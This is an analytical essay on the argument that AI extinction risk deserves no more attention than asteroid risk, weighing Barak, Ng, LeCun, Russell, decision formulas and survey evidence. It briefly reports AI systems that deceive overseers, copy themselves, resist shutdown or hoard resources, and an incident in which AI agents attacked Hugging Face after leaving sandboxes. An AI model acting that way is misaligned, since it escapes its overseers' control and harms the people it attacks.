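# Dismissing existential risk from AI as not worth attention, and the comparison with asteroid risk

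## The argument for ignoring AI risk and the terms it uses

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers disagree widely about how likely that is. Many ordinary people who have heard of the risk do nothing about it. Some think the danger is imaginary. Others accept that AI might cause a catastrophe but think it deserves none of their attention. They argue that they cannot influence the outcome, and that they already live with the threat of an asteroid impact, which could also end humanity and which hardly anyone thinks about.

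Someone who accepts that AI may kill us all might still argue that it isn't worth worrying about. They might say that an asteroid may also kill us all and that they can't stop either one. Since they have never worried about asteroids, they see no reason to worry about AI.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused AI developers of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). An editorial in The Indian Express, *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* (2026), summed up the general response as "What's all the fuss about?" and put AI at the back of a queue of threats that already included nuclear weapons and rising seas. Craig Oliver (2026) writes in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?* that the trainers at his gym dismissed the risk more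 casually, telling him that there is always a scare and that everyone would be fine.

The trainers were making a prediction, and Oliver answers it by comparing their shrug to the one that followed the Millennium Bug, a fault in the way computers stored dates that many people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. He points out that nothing much happened because thousands of people had spent two years fixing the dates. That is a good reply to anyone who infers safety from past false alarms, but it has less force against someone who accepts the danger and denies only that it is their concern. A shopkeeper in 1998 who could not program could have believed every warning about the bug and reasonably left it to the programmers.

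Belief in the danger is common, at least in the United States. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. The blog interprets the two figures as a sign that people believe in the danger and carry on as before. That may well be true, but someone who finds chatbots useful can also worry, give money or write to a politician, so the figures don't show how many of the 53% have set the matter aside.

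### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the dismissal looks like this:

1. Whether AI causes a catastrophe is outside my control.
2. Only what I can affect deserves my attention.
3. I already ignore asteroids on these grounds, and I am right to.
4. So I should ignore AI.

Premises 1 and 2 would yield the conclusion without the asteroid comparison. The comparison is meant to support premise 2, a strong principle that is hard to accept without support. If people already follow this principle for asteroids and nobody thinks them foolish, consistency seems to require following it for AI too.

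That support depends on the words "on these grounds", which require lack of control to be the reason people ignore asteroids. They may instead ignore them because large impacts are so rare, or because they assume astronomers are keeping watch. Neither of these reasons would support premise 2. Applying the first to AI would require showing that an AI catastrophe is about as rare, and applying the second would require showing that somebody competent is doing the equivalent job for AI.

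"Outside my control" is also ambiguous. It can mean that I cannot determine whether the catastrophe happens, which is true of nearly everyone, or that nothing I do changes its probability, which is a much stronger claim. The argument depends on the stronger claim. A smoker cannot determine whether he gets lung cancer, but he can lower the odds by quitting, so nobody would tell him to ignore the risk. The Indian Express compares the public to a smoker who keeps smoking despite knowing the harm. The comparison is imperfect because a smoker who quits removes much of his own risk, whereas a person who gives up chatbots barely changes anyone's.

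Nick Bostrom's founding paper on the subject, *Existential Risks* (2002), held that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if it is fairly probable and if our actions can make it much more or less probable. Premise 2 is similar but says "my" instead of "our", and by "our" Bostrom means humanity's. People together can be well able to change a risk that none of them could change alone. Rob Wiblin (2026) makes this distinction in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, where he calls each person's effect modest and the public's enormous.

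### Worry, effort and public priority

"Ignore AI" can mean that people should not worry about the risk, that they should not spend their own time or money on it, or that governments should not make it a priority. A good reason for one of these is often a poor reason for another, but people who argue about the subject regularly switch between them.

An aircraft mechanic can accept "do not worry" and reject the other two conclusions without inconsistency. She does not lie awake thinking about crashes, but she spends her working day preventing them and would be appalled if the government closed the air safety regulator.

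The case against worry is the easiest to make, because worry is unpleasant and does not by itself change the odds of anything. Yann LeCun, a prominent computer scientist who thinks talk of extinction is badly overblown, says in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), therapists Jenny and Justin Matthews report more clients with anxiety about AI. They advise limiting how much one reads about it and putting time and energy into what one can control until there is more concrete information. This is sensible as treatment for anxiety. As general guidance, it discourages effort as well as worry, and a person who followed it strictly would leave others to gather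 the concrete information.

Telling people that they have no control may not even calm them. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told William Broad and Cade Metz (*AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, 2026) that AI causes such concern because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it. Soumaya Keynes (2026), in a column that *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, cites the statistician David Spiegelhalter's list of "fear factors", which includes lack of control, novelty and the capacity for catastrophe. AI has every feature on the list. So the fact in premise 1 tends to make people more afraid, although the dismissal uses it as a reason to be less afraid.

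People can separate effort from worry in practice as well as in theory. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rates the risk high and writes about it constantly, yet in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* he urges readers to live a normal life, partly because doing so will make them more effective. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), makes a different distinction, between those who work on the risk and everyone else. Its writer, who is indirectly in the first group, thinks many capable people and a good deal of money should go into defence against the risk, but doubts that everyone else needs to rearrange their lives.

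Kevin Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, finds this sort of separation hard to accept. He was responding to a video in which the historian Rutger Bregman told viewers to panic and then suggested that they call their representatives, protest, donate and talk to people. Foster thinks it ludicrous to believe that the world is about to end and respond by calling a senator. He has a point that a phone call is an odd thing to suggest to someone who has just been told to panic. But the size of a threat does not determine what a given person can do about it, and a small act can be the best one available.

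The original argument is furthest from showing that AI risk shouldn't be a public priority. To show that governments should leave AI alone, premise 1 would have to read "outside anyone's control", and one citizen's powerlessness doesn't establish that. It may even be a reason for governments to act. Bostrom describes reductions in existential risk as global public goods, meaning that everyone benefits from them whether or not they helped to pay. As with street lighting, it makes no sense for one person to pay for such a good alone, and people tend to leave the cost to others. Economists call this free riding, and it is a standard reason for governments to step in.

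### Basic terms

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this wording, machines that killed every human and went on thinking would count as intelligent life that came from Earth. Later writers usually refer to humanity instead, which avoids this problem. Bostrom clearly means to include that case, since he lists a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, among his extinction scenarios. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

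Extinction risk is narrower than existential risk and covers only outcomes in which no humans survive. If, to use invented figures, there were a 2% chance that AI kills everyone and a further 3% chance that it leaves survivors under a tyranny that can never end, the extinction risk would be 2% and the existential risk 5%. A war that killed billions and allowed a slow recovery would count as neither, although, as Keynes remarks, it is perfectly natural to see little difference between billions dead and everyone dead.

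Bostrom treats "risk" as relative to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because those who had to decide could not rule that out.

The expected value of an act or situation is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If there is a 1% chance of an accident that would kill 500 people and a 99% chance that nobody dies, the expected death toll is five.

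A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If a river has flooded a town four times in 200 years, the base rate is about 2% a year. To calculate one, an analyst has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one. This is easy for floods on a single river. It is manageable for asteroids too because, as Bostrom notes, smaller impacts help to quantify the larger ones. Most other existential risks have no precedent. In *AI Reference Classes*, Zachary Freitas Groff (2023) collects candidate classes for AI and warns that they can use different units. Some risks recur every year, like the risk of an asteroid strike, while others attach to a single event, like the invention of a new kind of system, so yearly and per-event figures must be converted before they can be compared.

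The term that matters most to premise 1 is the difference-making probability of an act, which is the probability that the act decides whether the catastrophe happens. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and one person's work would lower it to 9.9999%. The chance falls by 0.0001 percentage points (a fall from 10% to 9% is one percentage point), so the difference-making probability is one in a million. In its bold form, premise 1 is the claim that this probability is zero. Here it is above zero, though too small to call control.

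Most accounts of the catastrophe involve misuse or loss of control. Misuse means that people use AI to do enormous harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon or crippling critical infrastructure. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Axios describes systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist shutdown, and a worse case in which AI improves AI faster than humans can follow. Broad and Metz mention a slower path, in which AI hoards the world's economic resources and leaves people without food or housing.

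### What the asteroid stands for

Premise 3 uses the asteroid as an example of an uncontrollable risk, which it was for most of history. Bostrom writes that a species-destroying impact was probably the only significant existential risk before the mid-twentieth century, and that nobody then could do anything about it.

Elsewhere, the asteroid is an example of a negligible risk, whether or not it can be controlled. According to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*, LeCun puts the probability of doom from AI below that of an asteroid impact. Broad and Metz report that NASA rates the chance of an impact this century that would endanger human existence at essentially zero. This comparison between AI and asteroids is a claim about probability, and a person could accept it while believing that both risks are easy to control.

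Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, uses the same tiny number against AI, as a limit on acceptable risk. In December 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, reported in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk from human-level AI should be no higher than the background risk from asteroids and similar threats. He put the level humanity would accept at around 1 in 100 million a year, or roughly one in a million a century. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far higher, and he saw nothing in them to suggest that AI is close to that level.

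In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell also uses the example of an asteroid that astronomers have already seen coming, which would set off an emergency project decades ahead. His two views are consistent, because one concerns the background rate of impacts and the other concerns a particular object on a collision course. An asteroid can also appear among the dangers that AI might help to avert, on the reasoning that better technology would find and deflect an incoming object sooner, so slowing AI down would carry its own risk.

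Comparisons between AI and asteroids support different conclusions. Comparing AI to an asteroid that is very unlikely to hit, or to one that nobody could stop, favours leaving AI alone, but for unrelated reasons. Evidence that an AI catastrophe is likely would weaken only the first comparison, and evidence that people can prevent one would weaken only the second. Comparing AI to an asteroid already heading for Earth supports urgent work, while using asteroid risk as the standard for acceptable risk supports requiring proof that AI is safe. The possibility that AI could help deflect an asteroid is a reason to develop it faster. Some of these arguments conflict. If asteroid impacts are too rare to think about, preventing one is a weak reason to rush AI.

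## The case that individuals should set the risk aside

A better defence of ignoring AI risk does not rely on the asteroid comparison. Boaz Barak is a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, trying to get AI systems to do what people intend. He wrote *You will be OK* for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many people expect AI to end badly, because a post there had made him concerned for the younger ones. He argues that if there is a probability X of doom that you cannot control, it is best to concentrate on the remaining 1−X and not worry constantly about X. He points to the Americans and Russians who grew up with a real chance of total nuclear war and still went about their lives.

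Barak means this as advice about daily life. He thinks planners should worry about even improbable catastrophes, and that companies and societies should worry about this one unless its probability is practically zero. He tells readers to hold governments and AI companies, including his own, responsible for preparing for the worst. Part of his job is to lower X, but he says even people with such jobs shouldn't worry all the time, for the sake of their health and their work.

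So many readers objected to the title that he added an addendum on 1 January 2026. He explained that "You will be OK" is partly a prediction that AI will most likely improve most people's lives enormously, and partly a working hypothesis that people should live day to day as if they will be OK, even though they may not be. Someone who puts X at 60% has to reject the prediction but could still adopt the working hypothesis.

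### Planning for survival

Barak gives no formula, but the working hypothesis follows from a standard one. Let a be something a person might do, such as taking a job. Let U(a, survival) be how well their life goes if they do it and no catastrophe comes, and U(a, doom) how well it goes if one does. If X is the same whatever they do, the expected value of the act is

EU(a) = (1−X)·U(a, survival) + X·U(a, doom).

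Suppose a catastrophe will come in ten years or not at all, and someone is choosing between two jobs, each worth 20 units of wellbeing over those ten years. If there is no catastrophe, the first job is worth another 60 units after that and the second another 50. If X, the probability of catastrophe, is 20%, the first job has an expected value of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68, and the second 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60. If X is 90%, the figures are 26 and 25. The first job is better at any X below 100%, because the two jobs are worth the same if the catastrophe happens, so their expected values differ by the 10-unit difference given survival, multiplied by 1−X.

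This result holds even if X is large or unknown, so two people who disagree wildly about the odds should still take the same job. The risk might deserve no attention at all in such a choice, since nothing a person could learn about X would change what they ought to do.

The result depends on two assumptions, that X does not depend on the act and that life before doom doesn't either. Both can fail.

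### When an early end changes the plan

Saving and studying mean giving something up now for a reward later, so they are worth less if doom comes early. Suppose a long degree is worth 10 units over the next ten years and 80 afterwards, while starting work immediately is worth 20 and then 60. The degree is worth more in total if the person survives (90 against 80), but less if doom comes at the end of the ten years (10 against 20). The two options are equally good when X, the chance of doom, is 50%, so a person who puts X at 20% should study and a person who puts it at 60% should work.

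The break-even point is lower when the degree is only slightly better given survival. If it beat work by 82 to 80 in that case and still lost by 10 units given doom, an X of about 17% would tip the choice. Barak's rule is therefore safe for decisions that are clearly right in a normal future, but less safe for close ones.

Savings work the same way, except that the catastrophe has no fixed date. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year, someone saving for a pension 30 years away has a 74% chance of reaching it without one. At 5% a year, that falls to 21%. This is a good reason to save less, although perhaps not to stop saving.

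Mowshowitz recalls that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, were known for not saving for retirement because they expected to die first. He thinks this may not have been so foolish, given how close the Cold War came to nuclear war. He still advises saving, because money gives people ways to respond if the world becomes strange, and Americans who need their retirement savings early can withdraw them for a 10% penalty plus tax. He also advises against taking on debt, other than a mortgage, in the hope of never repaying it. Even someone sure that advanced AI would arrive by 2050 and almost certainly kill everyone would face a good chance of having to repay the money first.

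Mowshowitz also doubts that living for the moment works, because he thinks it is fun for a day or a month and then feels empty. He would pursue a few long-held ambitions sooner, and he tells people who want children to have them. His advice about ordinary life is nearly the same as Barak's, even though Mowshowitz thinks doom very likely and Barak thinks it unlikely. Mowshowitz adds that a person needs far less certainty to campaign about AI, or to work on it, than to gamble their finances on it. That seems right, because if the world carries on, losing the gamble does much more harm than losing some time to campaigning.

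Some people who replied to Barak wanted to plan for an early end. One wanted to know the odds so as to live without regrets and be ready to comfort others. Another, who had worked with hospice patients, thought it reasonable to put family before career if doom seemed likely enough. Barak answered that the hospice comparison was badly wrong because he does not think the probability is anywhere near that high. This is the right kind of answer, since the numbers above depend on X. But his rule was attractive because people could follow it without estimating X, and his answer means that people making these choices need at least a rough estimate.

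The Cold War example has a similar weakness. It shows that people can live normally under a threat, which nobody disputed, but not whether they did enough about it. One commenter argued that fairly simple preparations would have made a person much more likely to survive a nuclear war, and that the world underinvested in recovery because people wrongly assumed that either the war would not happen or everyone would die. Barak replied that the plan to build fallout shelters for most Americans had fizzled out by the 1970s. He did not claim that this was right, and he thought ordinary citizens should probably have done more for disarmament, but he thought they were still wise not to live in fear.

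### When the act changes the risk

The other assumption fails when X depends on the act. Mowshowitz makes this exception when he says that the risk of nuclear war should not radically change how people live unless their actions affect it, in which case they should do the multiplication.

Suppose an act lowers X by one in a million, and the person doing it values surviving at 60 units more than dying in year ten. The act gains them 0.00006 units, so almost any inconvenience outweighs it. If they value the survival of each of eight billion people as much as their own, it gains 480,000 units. Barak's rule is therefore close to correct for someone who cares only about their own future, but it may be badly wrong for someone who cares about everyone's. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, and an ordinary person's effect may not be anywhere near it.

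Several commenters thought Barak had skipped over this kind of case. One pointed out that people wear seatbelts and avoid smoking although their chance of dying in a car crash or from smoking is well under 50%, and that parents protect their children from much smaller dangers. The commenter put the threshold for "not worth thinking about" well below 1%, but granted that it matters a great deal whether you can affect the outcome. Barak agreed. His post had already told people to wear a seatbelt and stay off motorcycles, and then to put the danger out of their minds. The commenter admitted missing that part.

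Barak's answer works better for car crashes than for AI. A seatbelt takes a second to fasten and protects the person who wears it, but nothing comparable protects one person from extinction. Barak more or less acknowledged this when a young reader compared him to a man on a hill telling villagers on the beach not to fear a tsunami. He replied that, on existential risk, he was standing on two inches of sand. Individuals can only take precautions that lower the risk for everybody, such as supporting regulation, and common sense is no guide to how much time to spend on them.

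Another commenter imagined a ship's captain who learns that there is an 80% chance of hitting an iceberg and tells the crew to focus on the other 20%. A crew can steer, however, and Barak's advice is meant for people in the position of passengers. He exempts those in the position of the crew. But a different critic called the post a call to quietism, arguing that everyone in a democracy has some control over the decisions. Barak asked how it was one, and his text supports him, since it tells readers to press governments and companies.

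He was more explicit in *AI is a Meteor. Don't be a Dinosaur* (2026), an article for Harvard's graduating class that he shared on his blog, Windows on Theory. He urged students to use AI as much as they could, but also told them they had a right and a duty to speak up about how it is used. The meteor in the article is something for graduates to adapt to, and he explained that he meant their economic prospects, not their survival. A reader objected that for most people, earning a living is a matter of survival.

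### What is up to us

The idea of caring only about what one controls is much older than AI. The *Handbook* of Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher of the first and second centuries, begins by separating what is up to us, such as our judgements and desires, from what is not, such as our bodies, property and reputations. He taught that people make themselves miserable by staking their happiness on things that are not up to them.

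Epictetus draws a stricter division than Barak does. He puts health and property outside our control even though people plainly influence both, so on his view a career is no more "up to us" than the future of AI. But he doesn't conclude that people should neglect such things. In the *Discourses* he describes a traveller who can choose the captain, the sailors and the day of departure. If a storm then blows up, the traveller has done his part, and the ship is the captain's business. The traveller is calm because he has already chosen carefully, so the example is a good argument against dread but gives little reason to avoid effort.

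### Leaving it to others

Barak Gila, a former software engineer, argues more bluntly in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that "some likelihoods round to zero" and that anyone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2035 below 5% should stop worrying about it until 2030. He says that 10,000 other smart people think the risk is higher and can work on safety instead. Readers gave the post a negative score.

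A 5% chance is too large to treat as zero, even if a sensible person can ignore some smaller probabilities. Few people would board a plane that had a one in 20 chance of crashing. Gila's other point, about the division of labour, is better. People who take a risk more seriously will often be keener to work on it, and he calls their work valuable. But this supports leaving the work to them only if there are enough of them and they have what they need. His argument also depends on some people ignoring his advice and continuing to worry until 2030.

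### Uncertainty about the normal future

Some of Barak's younger readers said he had missed what troubled them. They worried about extinction, but also about choosing a degree or a career when experts disagree completely about what AI will do to the economy. One told him that uncertainty was no comfort and was in fact "the heart of the problem". Another, whom people regularly ask for career advice, could say only that things were changing too fast and that entry-level software work looked like a bad bet.

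In terms of the formula, these readers were asking about U(a, survival). If survival covers everything from mass unemployment to great abundance, a person may set doom aside entirely and still not know whether to study law. Barak conceded that he had addressed only part of what people worry about, and maybe not the most important part. He also expected most people's fortunes under AI to rise or fall together, and said that growth could pay for a much stronger safety net if politics allowed it. These points may be reassuring about the long run, but they don't help anyone decide what to study.

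### Evidence on worry, distress and action

Most people already seem to do what Barak advises. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two. That is roughly one in 14 of those who expect extinction, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. "Don't care" is too strong, since a voter may care about AI and still put two other issues above it. But believing in the danger appears to have very little effect on how people rank it.

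A minority of people do suffer from fear of an AI catastrophe. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, treats fear of a catastrophic future as its own category and links it to difficulty tolerating uncertainty. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a young person who read expert commentary on extinction and began to panic about the future and fear for their family, though a single online post doesn't show how common this is. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano's June 2023 survey of 402 Americans. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and lonelier and more neurotic people viewed AI's large-scale effects more negatively. The data are correlational, so they don't show whether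 fear of AI makes people unhappy or unhappy people are more likely to fear it.

Much of the concern about AI is for other people. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and that only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. If these results are typical, a calculation that counts only one's own future leaves out most of what worries people.

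It is harder to tell whether worry leads anyone to act. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event at which Soares himself argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. The median estimate of the risk, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. The audience had chosen to come, and the survey did not cover distress or anything they did afterwards.

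Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Jobs and children did best. The researchers suggest that people become defensive when reminded of death and dismiss the message. Most of the researchers work in advocacy or communications, and they favour campaigning on everyday harms, but the result counts against frightening people about extinction as a way to get them to act.

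A sense of powerlessness may matter more than fear. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked 251 Americans in 2024 how much various people and institutions could reduce the risk of extinction from any cause, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7. Governments averaged 5.78, companies 4.87 and typical citizens 3.04. So people tend to think they have a little influence and governments have a lot, which is close to Barak's position. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), even people who used AI every day and felt more capable for it were mostly sceptical about its effect on society, and an actor in Germany described "a feeling of powerlessness".

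Research on climate change suggests that this feeling can keep people from acting. According to *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, even concerned people may do nothing because they believe their actions do not matter, and showing them what small actions add up to may help. Barak's advice could easily discourage action instead. He tells readers to stop dwelling on what they can't control and also to hold governments to account, and someone who follows the first part may see little point in the second.

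## The case that AI risk, like asteroid risk, deserves little public attention

Barak tells individuals to put the danger out of their minds, but he wants governments to prepare for it. Other people think that both the public and governments should give AI catastrophe about the same low priority as asteroids. Some say the danger is remote, or that a few specialists can deal with it. Others say talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, or that AI will protect us from worse things.

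Public alarm is a poor guide to which risks deserve attention. Broad and Metz list AI alongside asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and solar eruptions, and quote Hammitt's remark that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". His example is that people think flying is more dangerous than driving, when it isn't. This tendency would explain why people fear AI more than asteroids even if the two were equally dangerous, but it doesn't show that they are. We know from crash statistics that flying is safer, and there are no comparable statistics for AI. Hammitt's example also shows that people can worry too little about a risk they are used to, such as driving.

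### Too far away

Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and co-founded the teaching company Coursera, made the best-known argument that the danger is too distant to worry about. According to a blog post, *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), he said in 2015 that there might be killer robots in the far future, but that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he used the comparison again at a conference the next year. According to an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he also said that sentient AI, if it ever came, might take hundreds or thousands of years.

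The comparison claims both that the problem is far off and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. The second claim matters more, because a distant problem can still be worth starting on early. Russell has replied that AI developers are more like people planning to move humanity to Mars without asking what everyone will breathe there. Ng's timetable is also for sentient AI, but the danger doesn't require sentience. In Bostrom's example, the superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculator needs only to be very good at achieving the goal it was given.

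Ng now relies less on the argument that the danger is far off. In September 2026 he called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). In October he said that the technology "just doesn't work that way" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'*). Earlier in the year, OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. Ng also called that incident a set of engineering problems and compared AI to aviation, which engineers made safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults.

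That fairly describes how most technology becomes safe, and, as Ng noted, the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to take the security of its agents more seriously. But aviation engineers could learn from crashes because each crash left nearly all of humanity alive. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that humanity probably gets only one chance with a dangerous superintelligence. Ng's method would still work if small failures come first and resemble the large one closely enough to teach engineers how to prevent it.

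Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, still argues that the danger is distant. "We are very far away," he told Broad and Metz in September 2026, adding that if he had to worry about either an AI or a virus escaping from a lab and killing millions, he would choose the virus. He may be right that the virus is the greater worry, but AI could rank second to a pandemic and still deserve a good deal of attention. The two dangers also overlap, because one fear about AI is that it will help unskilled people make viruses.

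Yann LeCun told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames the recent incidents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). A leak explains how an agent got out, but not why it then attacked somebody. LeCun's deeper reason, which he gave in a lecture covered by Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), is that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He then presented his own alternative, which learns a model of the world instead of predicting the next word. If he is right about both language models and his alternative, the danger from language models is remote, but human-like intelligence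 may not be.

A more careful version of the argument is that we can wait because we'll see the danger coming. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, point out that AI depends on people for its power, chips and raw materials. It could do without us only if mining, shipping, chip-making and construction were all automated, and people could intervene at each step towards that. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets or manipulate people into helping it. They are more sympathetic to the general idea of intervening early, and describe the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development as an application of it. A checkpoint is only useful if somebody is watching and can stop the work, so this argument is a reason for some public attention now.

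Ng has also estimated how improbable the catastrophe is. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he broke an AI takeover into three steps:

- A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than 1 in 1,000).
- The other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1 in 100).
- It gains the ability to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100).

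Multiplying these gives one in 10 million over a century, a tenth of the risk that Russell thought humanity would accept. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. Raising each figure tenfold would raise the result a thousandfold, to one in 10,000. The last figure also has to be an estimate for an AI capable enough to get past the other systems, which would be more likely than most to get hold of weapons. The calculation leaves out people who use AI to kill on purpose, a danger Ng discusses separately without estimating its probability.

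### Leaving it to specialists

Almost everyone accepts leaving the job of watching for asteroids to a few paid astronomers rather than the public. Some people would handle the risk of extinction from AI the same way. Richards and colleagues come close to this view, since they want some research on the risk to continue but don't want the risk to be a global priority. Even Ng, who sees no plausible path to extinction, asked the Senate to fund agencies such as the Department of Energy to study possible AI catastrophes and estimate their odds.

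This is a sensible way to deal with most technical dangers. It works only if the specialists exist, they have enough money, and other people act on what they find.

It isn't obvious who the specialists are. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, observes that if AI kills everyone by helping somebody design a virus, the immediate hazard is the virus. AI might speed up its invention, but if such a virus is possible, somebody may invent it without AI. He would spend more on epidemiology and global public health, and more on disarmament if the fear is nuclear war. If the fear is that AI will dominate people, he would turn to social scientists who study past domination. These are good suggestions, but they add to the list of people who need funding, and if AI brought the virus forward by ten years, there would be ten fewer years to prepare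 for it.

Even the narrower job would take more money. Ng warned the Senate that AI engineers are expensive and that the agencies would need more funding to hire them. Some of the people best placed to judge the risk work for the companies that build the systems, which gives them access but also gives their employers some control over what they study.

The hardest condition to meet is that someone heeds the specialists. Coxon resigned, complaining that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026) recounts both warnings in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* and advises readers not to worry about extinction. President Trump called such fears a "hoax", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings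 "cheap" and "made up", as NDTV Profit reports. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI instead called for greater safeguards and a slower pace, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*.

One reason not to defer to Hubinger is that LeCun and Ng, who are also specialists, think he is wrong. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that too many people who think about the risk fit every event into a story they have been telling for more than a decade. His criticism is a reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't establish what the evidence shows. Experts' worries are also more varied than the public argument suggests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three areas of AI risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice,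 weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities got 21.6%. If the public leaves the matter to specialists, it still has to decide what to do when they disagree.

The comparison with astronomers fails here because an astronomer who finds nothing doesn't ask anyone to give anything up, and no company makes money by bringing asteroids closer. An AI specialist who finds a serious danger may ask firms to delay products worth billions. The firms have a strong financial reason to resist, and politicians are unlikely to overrule them if voters have never heard of the problem. The public can leave the research to specialists, but the specialists will probably need public support to get those products delayed.

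### Distraction from present harms

Many critics think the public already pays too much attention to the risk of extinction from AI. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems, so making this risk a global priority would take time and money from work on surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and lost jobs. They use asteroids as a precedent, because society spends relatively little on deflecting them, given that an impact is improbable and climate change is more pressing.

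Ng told the Senate that sensational worries might use up lawmakers' limited attention, and that some students were avoiding AI because they didn't want to contribute to human extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) takes the present harms of AI seriously and thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about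 its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

If extinction talk distracts people from immediate harms, those who read the extinction headlines should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the differences in points. "Not significant" means the difference could easily be due to chance after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

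| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
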